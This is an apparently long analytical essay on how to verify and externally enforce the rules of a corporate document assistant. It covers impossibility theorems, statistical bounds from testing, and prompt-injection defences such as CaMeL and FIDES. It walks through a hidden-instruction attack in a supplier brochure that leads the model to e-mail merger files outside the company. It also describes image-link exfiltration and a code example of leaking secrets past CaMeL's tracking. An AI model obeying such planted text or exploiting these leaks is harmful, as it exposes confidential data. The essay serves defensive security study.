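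The gatekeeper can still clear many scripts, such as any that contain no mail command. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checkable set of rules can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one, because such a set could be used to solve the halting problem. He also shows how to construct, for any set of sound rules, a safe program that those rules cannot clear. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rules and misbehaves only if it finds one. Sound rules cannot issue that certificate, because the program would then find it and misbehave. The program is therefore safe, but the gatekeeper can never clear it.

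For confidentiality, even violations can be impossible to confirm. Pérez-Acle counts a program as confidential if it publishes the same output whichever of two secrets it holds. Two runs that agree so far may differ later, so watching them can't establish compliance. A leak is obvious when the two outputs differ in the same place. But if one run has published a line and the other has published nothing, the second may have stopped for good, which would be a leak, or it may be slow. This result depends on a definition that ignores timing, although a real attacker might learn something from how long an answer takes.

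A rule that every request must eventually get an answer has the same difficulty. A request that is still waiting may be answered later, and a thousand answered requests don't show that the next one will be.

### What a time limit changes

In practice a company would stop a script that ran too long. If every script gets at most T steps, the gatekeeper can determine whether a script obeys the mail rule by running it in isolation for T steps. Checking the confidentiality rule takes two such runs, and the response rule takes one for each input the company wants covered.

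No checker can be right about every script and always be much faster than simulating the script for the whole period. Someone could write a script that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite, sending the forbidden mail if the verdict is "safe" and doing nothing if it is "unsafe". If the verdict arrives early enough for the script to act on it within the period, it is wrong. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers this way, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole period was right every time. Each of the other seven, including one that simulated half the period, was wrong at every limit about the script written against it.

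In principle, these results don't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. But a program that uses only 100 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰ states, and an always-correct checker may need roughly that many steps. Franco and Gershenson similarly find that safety under finite limits is decidable but PSPACE-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

### A list that can leave things out

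Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper can work under certain conditions. A company usually needs only certain programs to run, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every possible program correctly. It needs a list that includes every program it must allow and no program that breaks the rule. If an algorithm can always decide whether a program is on the list, the gatekeeper always reaches a verdict. If an algorithm can only confirm that a program is on the list, the gatekeeper can still allow every required program, but it may keep others waiting forever. If neither kind of list exists, no gatekeeper can allow every required program without also allowing some that break the rule.

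For the document assistant, O might be the scripts that add up, sort or average spreadsheet columns. A could then be all scripts built only from commands for reading a spreadsheet and doing arithmetic. The Goldbach script isn't in A, because it contains a mail command. A would also leave out some harmless scripts, but the company never promised to run them. Similarly, the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs that extend an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

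The approach fails if the company insists on allowing every safe script, and even a modest list rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured how many, using all possible miniature programs with three to five states. A list of only the programs with no forbidden action anywhere admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a list of only the programs that publish nothing admitted 35.3% of the safe programs with three states and 10.9% of those with five. These lists are deliberately crude, and a better one would presumably admit more.

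### How often the problem arises

To find out how common the difficult programs are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. A test that covered only the first 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in total, and a 128-step test missed none.

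The confidentiality test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length, however far beyond 64 steps it ran. In the cases Pérez-Acle analysed, both runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so at any cut-off one output was longer than the other.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. That seems right for random programs, but he doesn't claim that his result gives an error rate for real software. A script that emails a report to the auditors on the last day of each quarter is ordinary, and a short trial run in February would miss the email. Attackers can also add a delay on purpose, so the low error rate among random programs is no reassurance about attacks.

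### What follows for one restricted system

These theorems show that no single method can judge every possible program, but a particular system may still be possible to check. Pérez-Acle suggests asking whether the agent submits code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time; whether the rule concerns visible behaviour; and whether every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. His main impossibility theorems apply only if all three answers are yes.

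The first answer is no, because the original document assistant searches, answers and sends e-mail but submits no programs. To enforce its e-mail rule, a program only has to compare each recipient with a list of permitted addresses, which always finishes quickly. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees and can stop every action enforces exactly any rule that names the forbidden actions. Whether engineers can put such a monitor around a real product is a practical question. A guarantee can be available for one named action, although it would cover only that action. Brcic and Yampolskiy are therefore too sweeping when they conclude from their survey that impossibility theorems of this kind "deny 100%-guarantees for security". Franco and Gershenson warn that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely together, so the company would need to check again if it connected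 the assistant to a supplier's agent.

None of the theorems applies to the ban on legal advice until someone specifies which answers count as legal advice. A list of forbidden phrases would be decidable but would miss most of the advice the company is worried about. A definition based on what an answer would lead a reader to do is closer to what the company wants to ban, but Amer and colleagues show that idealised versions of such rules are undecidable.

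If a company can't test every input or enforce the rule exactly, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. None of the impossibility theorems rules out such a claim, and the company can gather evidence for it by running trials.

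## How low a failure rate can trials without a failure support?

Suppose the company draws 3,000 requests at random from those its employees have sent, runs them through the document assistant and finds no violation. The violation rate p might still not be zero. If every request has the same chance p of causing a violation, independently of the others, then n requests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.01%, 3,000 requests would all pass about 74% of the time, so the clean result is no reason to doubt that rate. At 1% they would practically never all pass. Statisticians usually reject the rates at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance, which leaves

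p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The right-hand side is the upper bound at 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with the observations. It is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 trials without a violation, the bound is 0.1%, or 10 violations on an ordinary day of 10,000 requests.

| Trials | Violations still possible if the trials found none | Violations still possible if they found one |
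|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 a day | 160 a day |
| 3,000 | 10 a day | 16 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 a day | 1.6 a day |
| 300,000 | 36 a year | 58 a year |
| 11 million | 1 a year | 1.6 a year |

The assistant handles 3.65 million requests a year, so the last row amounts to three years of requests. At any request volume, a company needs about three years' worth of trials without a violation to support a claim of no more than one violation a year on average.

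*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below the bound. The choice of 95% is a convention. *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report on driverless cars, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At 50% confidence, the same 3,000 trials would support a rate of 0.023%, less than a quarter of the rate supported at 95%.

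### When one trial fails

If one of the n trials ends in a violation, the probability of seeing at most one violation is used instead, which is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 4.7/n. To get back to a bound of 0.1%, the company would need about 4,750 trials in total, with no second violation.

The company has to choose the number of trials beforehand. Suppose it plans 3,000 trials, sees one violation and only then decides to extend the run to 4,750. An assistant with a true violation rate of 0.1% can now pass with either no violations in 3,000 trials or one in 4,750, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. That chance keeps rising if the company extends the run again after each further violation.

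Engineers will also want to repair the fault and leave the violation out of the count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) object in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. They see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure, so the count more or less starts again.

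### Rates too low to test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this arithmetic to a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait, on average, over a million years to see a single copy fail, or about 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

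Some engineers hoped to avoid the wait by fixing bugs one at a time, plotting how the failure rate fell and extending the line. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended that line and estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

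Kalra and Paddock did the zero-failure calculation for cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To support a claim that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough.

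The document assistant is easier to test than an aircraft or a car. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested much faster than they run in use, and the company can run a hundred copies of the assistant at once. At five seconds a request, 11 million trials would take less than a week. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though other writers often attribute one to them. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

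Deciding whether each trial passed may be too expensive. A program can compare 11 million recipients with a list of permitted addresses at almost no cost, but a lawyer who spent one minute checking each of 11 million answers for legal advice would need about a hundred working years.

### Starting from earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything the company knew before the trials. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution that describes someone's initial beliefs about the failure rate. Observations then update this distribution.

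A prior doesn't help much if it contains little knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini start with one that treats all failure rates as equally credible, and find that after a failure-free period there is an even chance of another equally long one. With this prior, 3,000 clean requests would give the assistant only a 23% chance of getting through the next day's 10,000 without a violation. A confident prior gives better numbers, but most of the confidence in the result comes from the prior, not the test. In another of their examples, an observer can conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they gave it about a 46% chance before the test began.

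Few people could honestly write down a full distribution. They might be able to defend a partial statement, such as "we are 80% confident that the rate is below 0.01%". Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review and extend, considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the most pessimistic. Suppose the company needs a rate of at most b and has confidence θ that the engineers have achieved a stricter target, ε. For a clean run, the most pessimistic prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most b is then

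θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

If b is 0.1% and ε is 0.01%, a company that is 90% confident beforehand needs about 830 clean trials to reach 95% confidence. A company that starts at 80% needs about 1,730, and one that starts at 50% needs 3,270. The last figure is more than the 3,000 or so that the ordinary bound requires, though the two kinds of 95% don't mean quite the same thing. If the limit is one violation a year, being 90% confident beforehand that the true rate is below one in ten years would reduce the 11 million trials to about 3 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could make testing driverless cars feasible if confidence in them is already fairly high.

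The 90% could come from a track record. If a supplier's five earlier assistants all met the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which again starts from ignorance, gives the sixth a chance of (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, of meeting it too. This assumes that the sixth closely resembles the others and that the first five are known to have met the requirement. For a very low failure rate, establishing that would itself have taken millions of trials. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that strong prior beliefs about software can usually be justified, and that seems at least as true of learned systems.

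### Extrapolating from near misses

Trials that pass may still contain information about rarer failures. A language model's answers vary, so a question that produced an acceptable answer may have had a small chance of producing a bad one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the question's elicitation probability. It estimates this from the probability the model assigns to a particular forbidden text, or by sampling many answers to the same question.

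Their forecasts depend on how the largest elicitation probability grows as the number of questions grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing legal advice, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps doing so with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

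Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with largest and smallest values, gives reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

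To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the questions to forecast how risky the riskiest question would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% when they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

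That is impressive for such a small sample, but the forecasts don't replace an upper bound. A 95% bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, whereas these forecasts would have falsely reassured a company in about a third of cases. The method is more useful as a warning, because if the line reaches dangerous values at the volume the company expects, engineers can start on a fix before anyone has seen a violation. Jones and colleagues also show that the total risk can be high even when no single request is risky. If each of 10,000 daily requests had a one-in-10,000 chance of a violation, the company would have at least one violation on 63% of days.

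The tests used at most a thousand times as many questions as the forecast did. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions, but Butler and Finelli's objection applies here. A model that is accurate for moderately rare failures may be wrong for much rarer ones, and nobody can run the trials needed to check. The method also needs failures that happen by chance. If the permission list for the merger files is out of date, the search component gives them to the wrong man every time he asks. The elicitation probability is then 1 for his question and 0 for most others, so there are no probabilities in between to measure.

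### Requests that resemble real ones

A bound on the failure rate from trials applies only to the mixture of requests in those trials. Reliability engineers use the term "operational profile" for a description of the kinds of input a system receives and how often it receives each. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

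Suppose 2% of employees' requests concern pay, and the assistant shows somebody a forbidden file in 1% of those. At 10,000 requests a day, that is two violations a day. If the testers wrote 3,000 questions about holidays, travel and printers, they would probably find no violations, and their upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate would apply only to questions on those topics.

Drawing the trials at random from the company's own logs largely solves this problem, provided that each request runs with the permissions of the person who sent it. A company that knows its profile can also run more trials on the dangerous requests. If 3,000 questions about pay all passed, the bound for that topic would be 0.1% of its 200 daily requests, or at most one violation every five days on average. The other 9,800 daily requests would still need their own trials. The logs can't contain requests about future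 events, such as next month's merger, and the bound becomes less reliable whenever the system or its use changes.

### Trials that fail together

Treating trials as independent means assuming that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. Testers can break this assumption without noticing, for example by writing 100 questions and having a program reword each one 30 times. If the rewordings of a question nearly always pass or fail together, the company has closer to 100 trials than 3,000, and the bound is about 3%, or 300 violations a day.

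Failures also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao describe software in which one failure corrupts the internal state and makes more failures likely, and systems whose inputs drift into a range that causes trouble and stay there. For the assistant, the job that copies permission lists from the personnel system might break for a few days each year. If the testers run all 3,000 trials on one afternoon when the job is working, they have in effect observed the job once.

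Spreading the trials over time strengthens the evidence. In *AI Assurance*, a paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) call a single passing run weak evidence and consistently high scores over several weeks strong evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the system's periods of more frequent failure last and how often they occur, which the company may not know.

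Salako and Zhao prove that good test results eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in a system if the assessor doubts that failures are independent and starts with too little confidence. Suppose the assistant is one of two kinds. A good one has independent violations at a rate of one in 100,000. A bad one leaks constantly, but only during long spells that cover 1% of its operating time. The good assistant has less than a one-in-20,000 chance of getting through a million requests cleanly, while the bad one will usually do so if the million fit between two spells. After a million clean requests, an assessor who had considered the bad kind a serious possibility should think it more likely than before. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a few failures even support more confidence than none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against long spells.

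Testers can address this by learning enough about how the system works to rule out long spells, or by monitoring the likely causes of such spells directly. Running more trials on the same afternoon would not help.

### Scores that can be wrong

A trial counts as clean only if a person or program judges it so. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once long tests become easy to run, doubts about the test set-up and scoring start to limit what a test can support. For the rules on files and e-mail, scoring means comparing identifiers or addresses against lists, and most of the doubt is about whether the lists are correct. For the rule on legal advice, the company would probably use another language model as the grader, because grading every trial would take a lawyer a hundred years.

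The grader's most harmful errors are the violations it misses. If it misses half of them, 3,000 trials with no recorded violations support a failure rate of 0.2% rather than 0.1%. To measure how many it misses, the company needs answers it already knows to be violations. A system that rarely fails produces few of these, so somebody has to write them, and they may be more obvious than real ones. If the grader catches all 50 violations in a planted set, the zero-failure formula shows that it might still miss almost 6% of similar violations, and the result is only weak evidence of how well it catches subtler ones.

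False alarms mostly cost money. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would produce about 11,000 false alarms in 11 million trials. People usually review the flagged answers and clear the false alarms. Unless someone also reviews a random sample of the answers that passed, these corrections can only lower the count of violations.

Adding a second grader helps less than it seems. Two graders that each miss 10% of violations will together miss 1% only if they make their mistakes independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two language models trained on similar text could easily misjudge the same borderline answers.

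The record should also distinguish between kinds of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study monitors that decide whether to intervene in a car's driving. Such a monitor can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. They show that if a log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the log cautiously. A log for the assistant should likewise separate needless refusals from leaks. Salako and Muhammad assume that the labels are right, and they name uncertain labels as a problem they haven't modelled.

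### An attacker who picks the worst request

The violation rate is the average chance that a request causes a violation, with each possible request weighted by how often employees send it. An attacker looks for the request most likely to cause a violation, however rarely employees send it.

Suppose one request in ten million contains a phrase that always makes the assistant reveal the pay committee's notes. In ordinary use, this would cause a violation about once every three years, and 11 million random trials would have about a one-in-three chance of missing it. If they did miss it, the company could truthfully report an upper bound of one violation a year, even though anyone who discovered the phrase could get the notes at any time.

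Adaptive attackers damage the method more than the other problems do, because an attacker who learns from each answer leaves no fixed population of requests to sample from. The company can reduce the other problems by drawing its trials from real logs, spreading them over months and having lawyers check a sample of the scores, and it can often estimate how far any remaining error moves the bound. GPT-5 Mini's perfect record against the standard attack didn't carry over to Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search, and more trials of the standard attack would have tightened the bound only for that attack. Jones and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from their forecasts for much the same reason.

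An attacker can also undermine the other assumptions. For example, a supplier's brochure with hidden instructions stays in the shared files and may redirect every request that retrieves it, so violations occur in bursts. The hidden text could also include instructions for the grader.

The company can still calculate a bound for attacks if it specifies which attacks the bound covers. If it drew 3,000 attacks at random from a large collection and none succeeded, it could fairly claim a failure rate of at most 0.1% for attacks drawn from that collection in the same way. The claim wouldn't cover an attack that somebody writes next week after studying the assistant.

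## Which boundaries can be enforced outside the model?

External enforcement means placing a control outside the model that blocks an action whatever the model outputs. For example, a future attack can change the model's output, but it can't get mail past a separate program that refuses all outside addresses. The company can enforce its rules on e-mail and documents this way, but it will have much more trouble enforcing its rule on legal advice.

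### What a monitor can enforce

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a component for operating systems called a reference monitor, which checks attempts by people or programs to use files and other resources. The monitor must check every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. A language model can't be the reference monitor for its own actions, because any text it reads may alter its behaviour and nobody can check billions of weights for mistakes. A short program that compares a recipient's address with a list can meet all three requirements.

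Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's actions and stopping the program before a forbidden one. According to Basin et al.'s (2012) summary, the rule must be a safety property: the actions in a single run are enough to decide whether that run complies, and a run complies only if nothing bad happens at any point in it. "Never sends e-mail outside the company" is a safety property. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper had trouble with two rules that are not safety properties, that every request eventually gets an answer and that the assistant's output doesn't depend on a secret.

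The monitor's rules may depend on earlier actions. Schneider describes such rules with security automata, which change state as a program acts and have no next state for a forbidden action. For the document assistant, an automaton could start in a state that allows mail to anyone in the company and, once the assistant opens a merger file, move to one that allows mail only to the merger team.

### One brochure, two configurations

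Suppose a saleswoman who is allowed to read the price list but not the merger files asks the assistant to summarize the supplier's brochure. The brochure contains hidden instructions to mail both the price list and the merger files to an outside address.

In the first configuration the model is the only safeguard, because the assistant's account can open every file. The attack then takes three steps:

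1. The search component fetches the brochure, and the model reads the hidden text.
2. The model follows it and searches for the two documents. The search component returns both.
3. The model calls the e-mail tool with the outside address, and the tool sends the message.

Nothing except the model's own behaviour could have interrupted this. The standing instructions forbid it, but the model followed the hidden text instead.

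In the second configuration, the search component checks the saleswoman's permissions before it returns anything, and a small program checks each recipient before the e-mail tool sends anything. The model follows the hidden text as before. The search component returns the price list, which the saleswoman may read, and withholds the merger files. When the model then tries to e-mail the price list, the recipient check blocks the message, so the assistant stays within both boundaries even though the attacker fully controls the model.

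The attacker can still do some damage. The summary may falsely claim that this supplier is the cheapest, or the assistant may mail the price list to every colleague. The prices could also leak if the chat window loads images from the web. The model can include an image link whose address contains the prices, and the saleswoman's browser will then send them to the attacker's server. The recipient check doesn't stop this, because it applies only to e-mails. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn about such links in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

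### Assuming that the model cooperates with the attacker

A tester who attacks the first configuration may well get a refusal from the model and record a pass. This mistakes the model's behaviour for enforcement by the system, which is the last of the four failure patterns in SC World's advisory. To avoid it, the tester should assume the model would cooperate with the forbidden request and check that something else blocks the action.

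The simplest way to test such a control is probably to leave the model out. A script can send the search component and the e-mail tool the calls that a hijacked model would make, using a junior employee's permissions. It can try outside addresses, internal mailing lists with outside subscribers, blind copies and calendar invitations. The testers don't need to find a jailbreak first, so they can spend all their time on the control. Every attempt also tests the control, whereas in an ordinary attack test it goes unused whenever the model refuses.

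The script still makes a finite number of calls, but the recipient check is short enough for a reviewer to read in full. Together, the reading and the trials can support a claim of "never", which trials on the whole assistant couldn't.

SC World's explainer groups the controls to test into "validation surfaces". It describes five of these, although it gives their number as six. For each one, the last column of the table applies the assumption that the model cooperates.

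| Surface | What the tester tries | Can the system pass if the model cooperates with the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context integrity | Hostile instructions in the standing instructions, users' messages, retrieved documents and data from other programs | No, because the test is whether the assistant keeps to its purpose |
| Retrieval scope | Queries for files the user may not read | Yes, if the search component blocks them before the model reads anything |
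| Tool and agent scope | Chains of calls that are each permitted but together exceed the assistant's job | Only if a control keeps track of the whole chain |
| Output handling | Outputs that would trigger automatic actions serious enough to need human review | Yes, if a program holds them back |
| Policy constraints | For each written rule, the situation it was written for | It depends on the rule |

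Prompt and context integrity is still worth testing, since an attacker has to work harder when a model is difficult to redirect. But passing these tests is evidence about the model tested, so a company that replaces the model no longer has that evidence for its system.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Permission and recipient checks leave the model free to choose any permitted action after it has read hostile text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose removing that freedom. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that do this to different degrees:

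- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- **Plan-then-execute:** the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and may return only something harmless, such as yes or no.
- **Dual LLM:** one model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools.
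- **Code-then-execute:** the planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software then runs.
- **Context minimisation:** the system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer, so that hostile wording in the request can't affect the answer.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the brochure and mail the summary to her manager. A privileged model sees only this request and writes a program:

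```
brochure = search("supplier brochure")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", brochure)
send_email(manager, summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program. The hidden text reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call tools. The text can ruin the summary, but it can't add a search for the merger files or change the recipient, because the program was complete before any model read the brochure.

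Even if the sequence of actions, or control flow, is fixed, the data can still do harm. If the employee asks the assistant to write to "the contact named in the brochure", the supplier chooses the recipient. CaMeL therefore labels each value by its source and tracks the labels as the program runs. Each tool can have a policy about which labels it accepts. For example, the e-mail tool might reject any address that comes from an untrusted document.

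CaMeL's protection therefore covers which tools run and what kinds of data reach them, if the labels and policies are right. It doesn't cover the wording of the summary or hostile text that the employee pastes into her own request.

The protection also lacks a proof. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways for secrets to get past CaMeL's tracking. One of them works like this:

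```
rich = True
other = True
if balance > limit: other = False
if other: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above the limit, the program sets `other` to False, and CaMeL labels `other` as secret. The program then skips the assignment on the fourth line, so `rich` stays True and CaMeL never labels it as secret. The last line then sends the mail. If the balance is below the limit, `rich` becomes False and no mail goes out, so the outsider can tell whether the balance is above the limit by whether the mail arrives.

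The other leak comes from the loop that restarts a failed program. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop runs outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. An attacker who can make the loop repeat often enough could recover the whole secret one bit at a time. An outsider might struggle to get the privileged model to write programs that leak this way, because it doesn't read untrusted documents. The leaks are still a reason not to call CaMeL's tracking a guarantee.

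### What the protection costs

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 tasks and nine attacks on each. They ran each test three times. With policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but when there was no attack, it completed the task in only 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of two models. With policies off, it completed 32 with one model and 34 with the other. The 95% interval around the 37.5% is wide, from about 11% to 64%, because there were only 16 different tasks.

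With policies off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 runs. Separating the plan from the documents stopped nearly all of them, partly because two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool call or file read that the task's program would never contain. Leaving the policies off also lets the agent complete more tasks, but these were fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew about the setting could concentrate on tasks where the agent's actions depend on the data. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, which again gave the file's author control over the agent's actions.

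CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful injections, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, the user told the agent to pay whatever a document specified, and the attacker had written the document. In the other, the benchmark wrongly counted a quoted hotel review as a successful attack.

CaMeL's labels are an example of information-flow control, which tracks where data comes from and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each value two labels. The integrity label records whether the value is trusted, and the confidentiality label can record who may read it. A value computed from several others is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read all of them may read it.

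FIDES puts untrusted results into variables that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. This isn't enough if the next step depends on what a document contains. For example, the assistant may need to create a calendar entry only when an e-mail asks for a meeting. A quarantined model can then read the e-mail and answer yes or no. The sender can still force the wrong answer, but can't use a yes or no to pass an instruction to the planning model.

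On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policies. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policies off and none with them on. No attacks succeeded against the basic agent either once Costa and colleagues gave it policies, so the advantage of FIDES's more elaborate design was that it could still complete more tasks.

| System and model | AgentDojo suite | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
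|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, GPT-4o | Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Banking | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | Banking | not tested | 75.0% |
| Basic agent, GPT-4o | Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Slack | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| TypeGuard | Slack | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| CaMeL | Slack | not given | 33.3% |

The first two rows for each suite come from Costa and colleagues. The others come from Garby and colleagues, who took the last two from TypeGuard's developers. Comparisons between the research groups are rough because the models and policies differ.

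Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, in their own programming language. They have a machine-checked proof that, for every program in the language, secrets can affect what an outsider sees only through whether the program finishes. Randori runs each program on invented data first, so that error messages can't bring untrusted text back to the planning model. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

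Randori's 75% should be discounted somewhat, because Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies and lets its plans "endorse" an untrusted value, or relabel it as trusted. Without this option, one model's score fell from 36 tasks to 30. Both successful attacks exploited endorsement in a task where the user asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Blocking that attack also means refusing the task. Tacit, another 2026 system, stopped all but one of 1,926 attacks, and the exception was the same hotel-review false alarm.

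A system can also ask the user for approval when a policy blocks an action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so the number of requests matters. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that a basic agent without information-flow control needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many human interventions as agents with it, while completing the same share of tasks.

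How well user approval protects data also depends on what the user approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an agent that needs approval for each message it sends. If the approval covers any use of the e-mail tool, a hijacked model can use that approval to send private data before the planned reply goes out. Tying the approval to the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the reply may still learn whether the private data matches the reply.

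Dongol also proves a result about a simpler control, which he calls a fence. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that hidden instructions could use. He compares this agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. Under his assumptions, the fenced agent can leak only what the imaginary one could also leak. If the system withdraws the e-mail tool even one step after the agent reads the brochure, a hijacked model may have time to send something.

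The proof requires the agent to settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted, and it assumes that each injection causes a single tool call. The document assistant chooses its next step after each result, so the company would have to redesign it before the proof could apply. The proof covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injection that deletes a file. A fence that blocks every tool would also satisfy the theorem, but it would make the assistant useless.

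### Rules about meaning

The boundary "gives no legal advice" has no equivalent of the recipient check. The company could put a filter between the model and the employee, but the filter would have to judge what an answer means, so it would probably be another language model. It would still depend on learned behaviour, even though it would be outside the assistant's model. Nasr and colleagues got past several such detectors with adaptive attacks.

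The company can enforce a narrower rule if it accepts a less useful assistant. For questions about contracts, a program could display the clause the model chooses word for word, add the legal department's telephone number and discard anything the model writes. The employee would get no advice in the model's own words, though the model could still choose a misleading clause. Like Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, the program would block some harmless requests.

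### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Information-flow control would have stopped the manager from having the assistant e-mail a summary of the pay committee's notes to forty people. The summary would inherit the notes' list of permitted readers, and the e-mail tool would block sending it to anyone else. A recipient check that checks only addresses can't enforce that restriction.

The labels don't help when the assistant works out the committee's decision from files that everyone may read, because the answer is then labelled as open too. Someone would have to notice that the combination of files is sensitive and write a rule to block it. SC World recommends testing chains of permitted calls for this reason, but testers can try only the combinations they think of.

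### Certificates for neural networks

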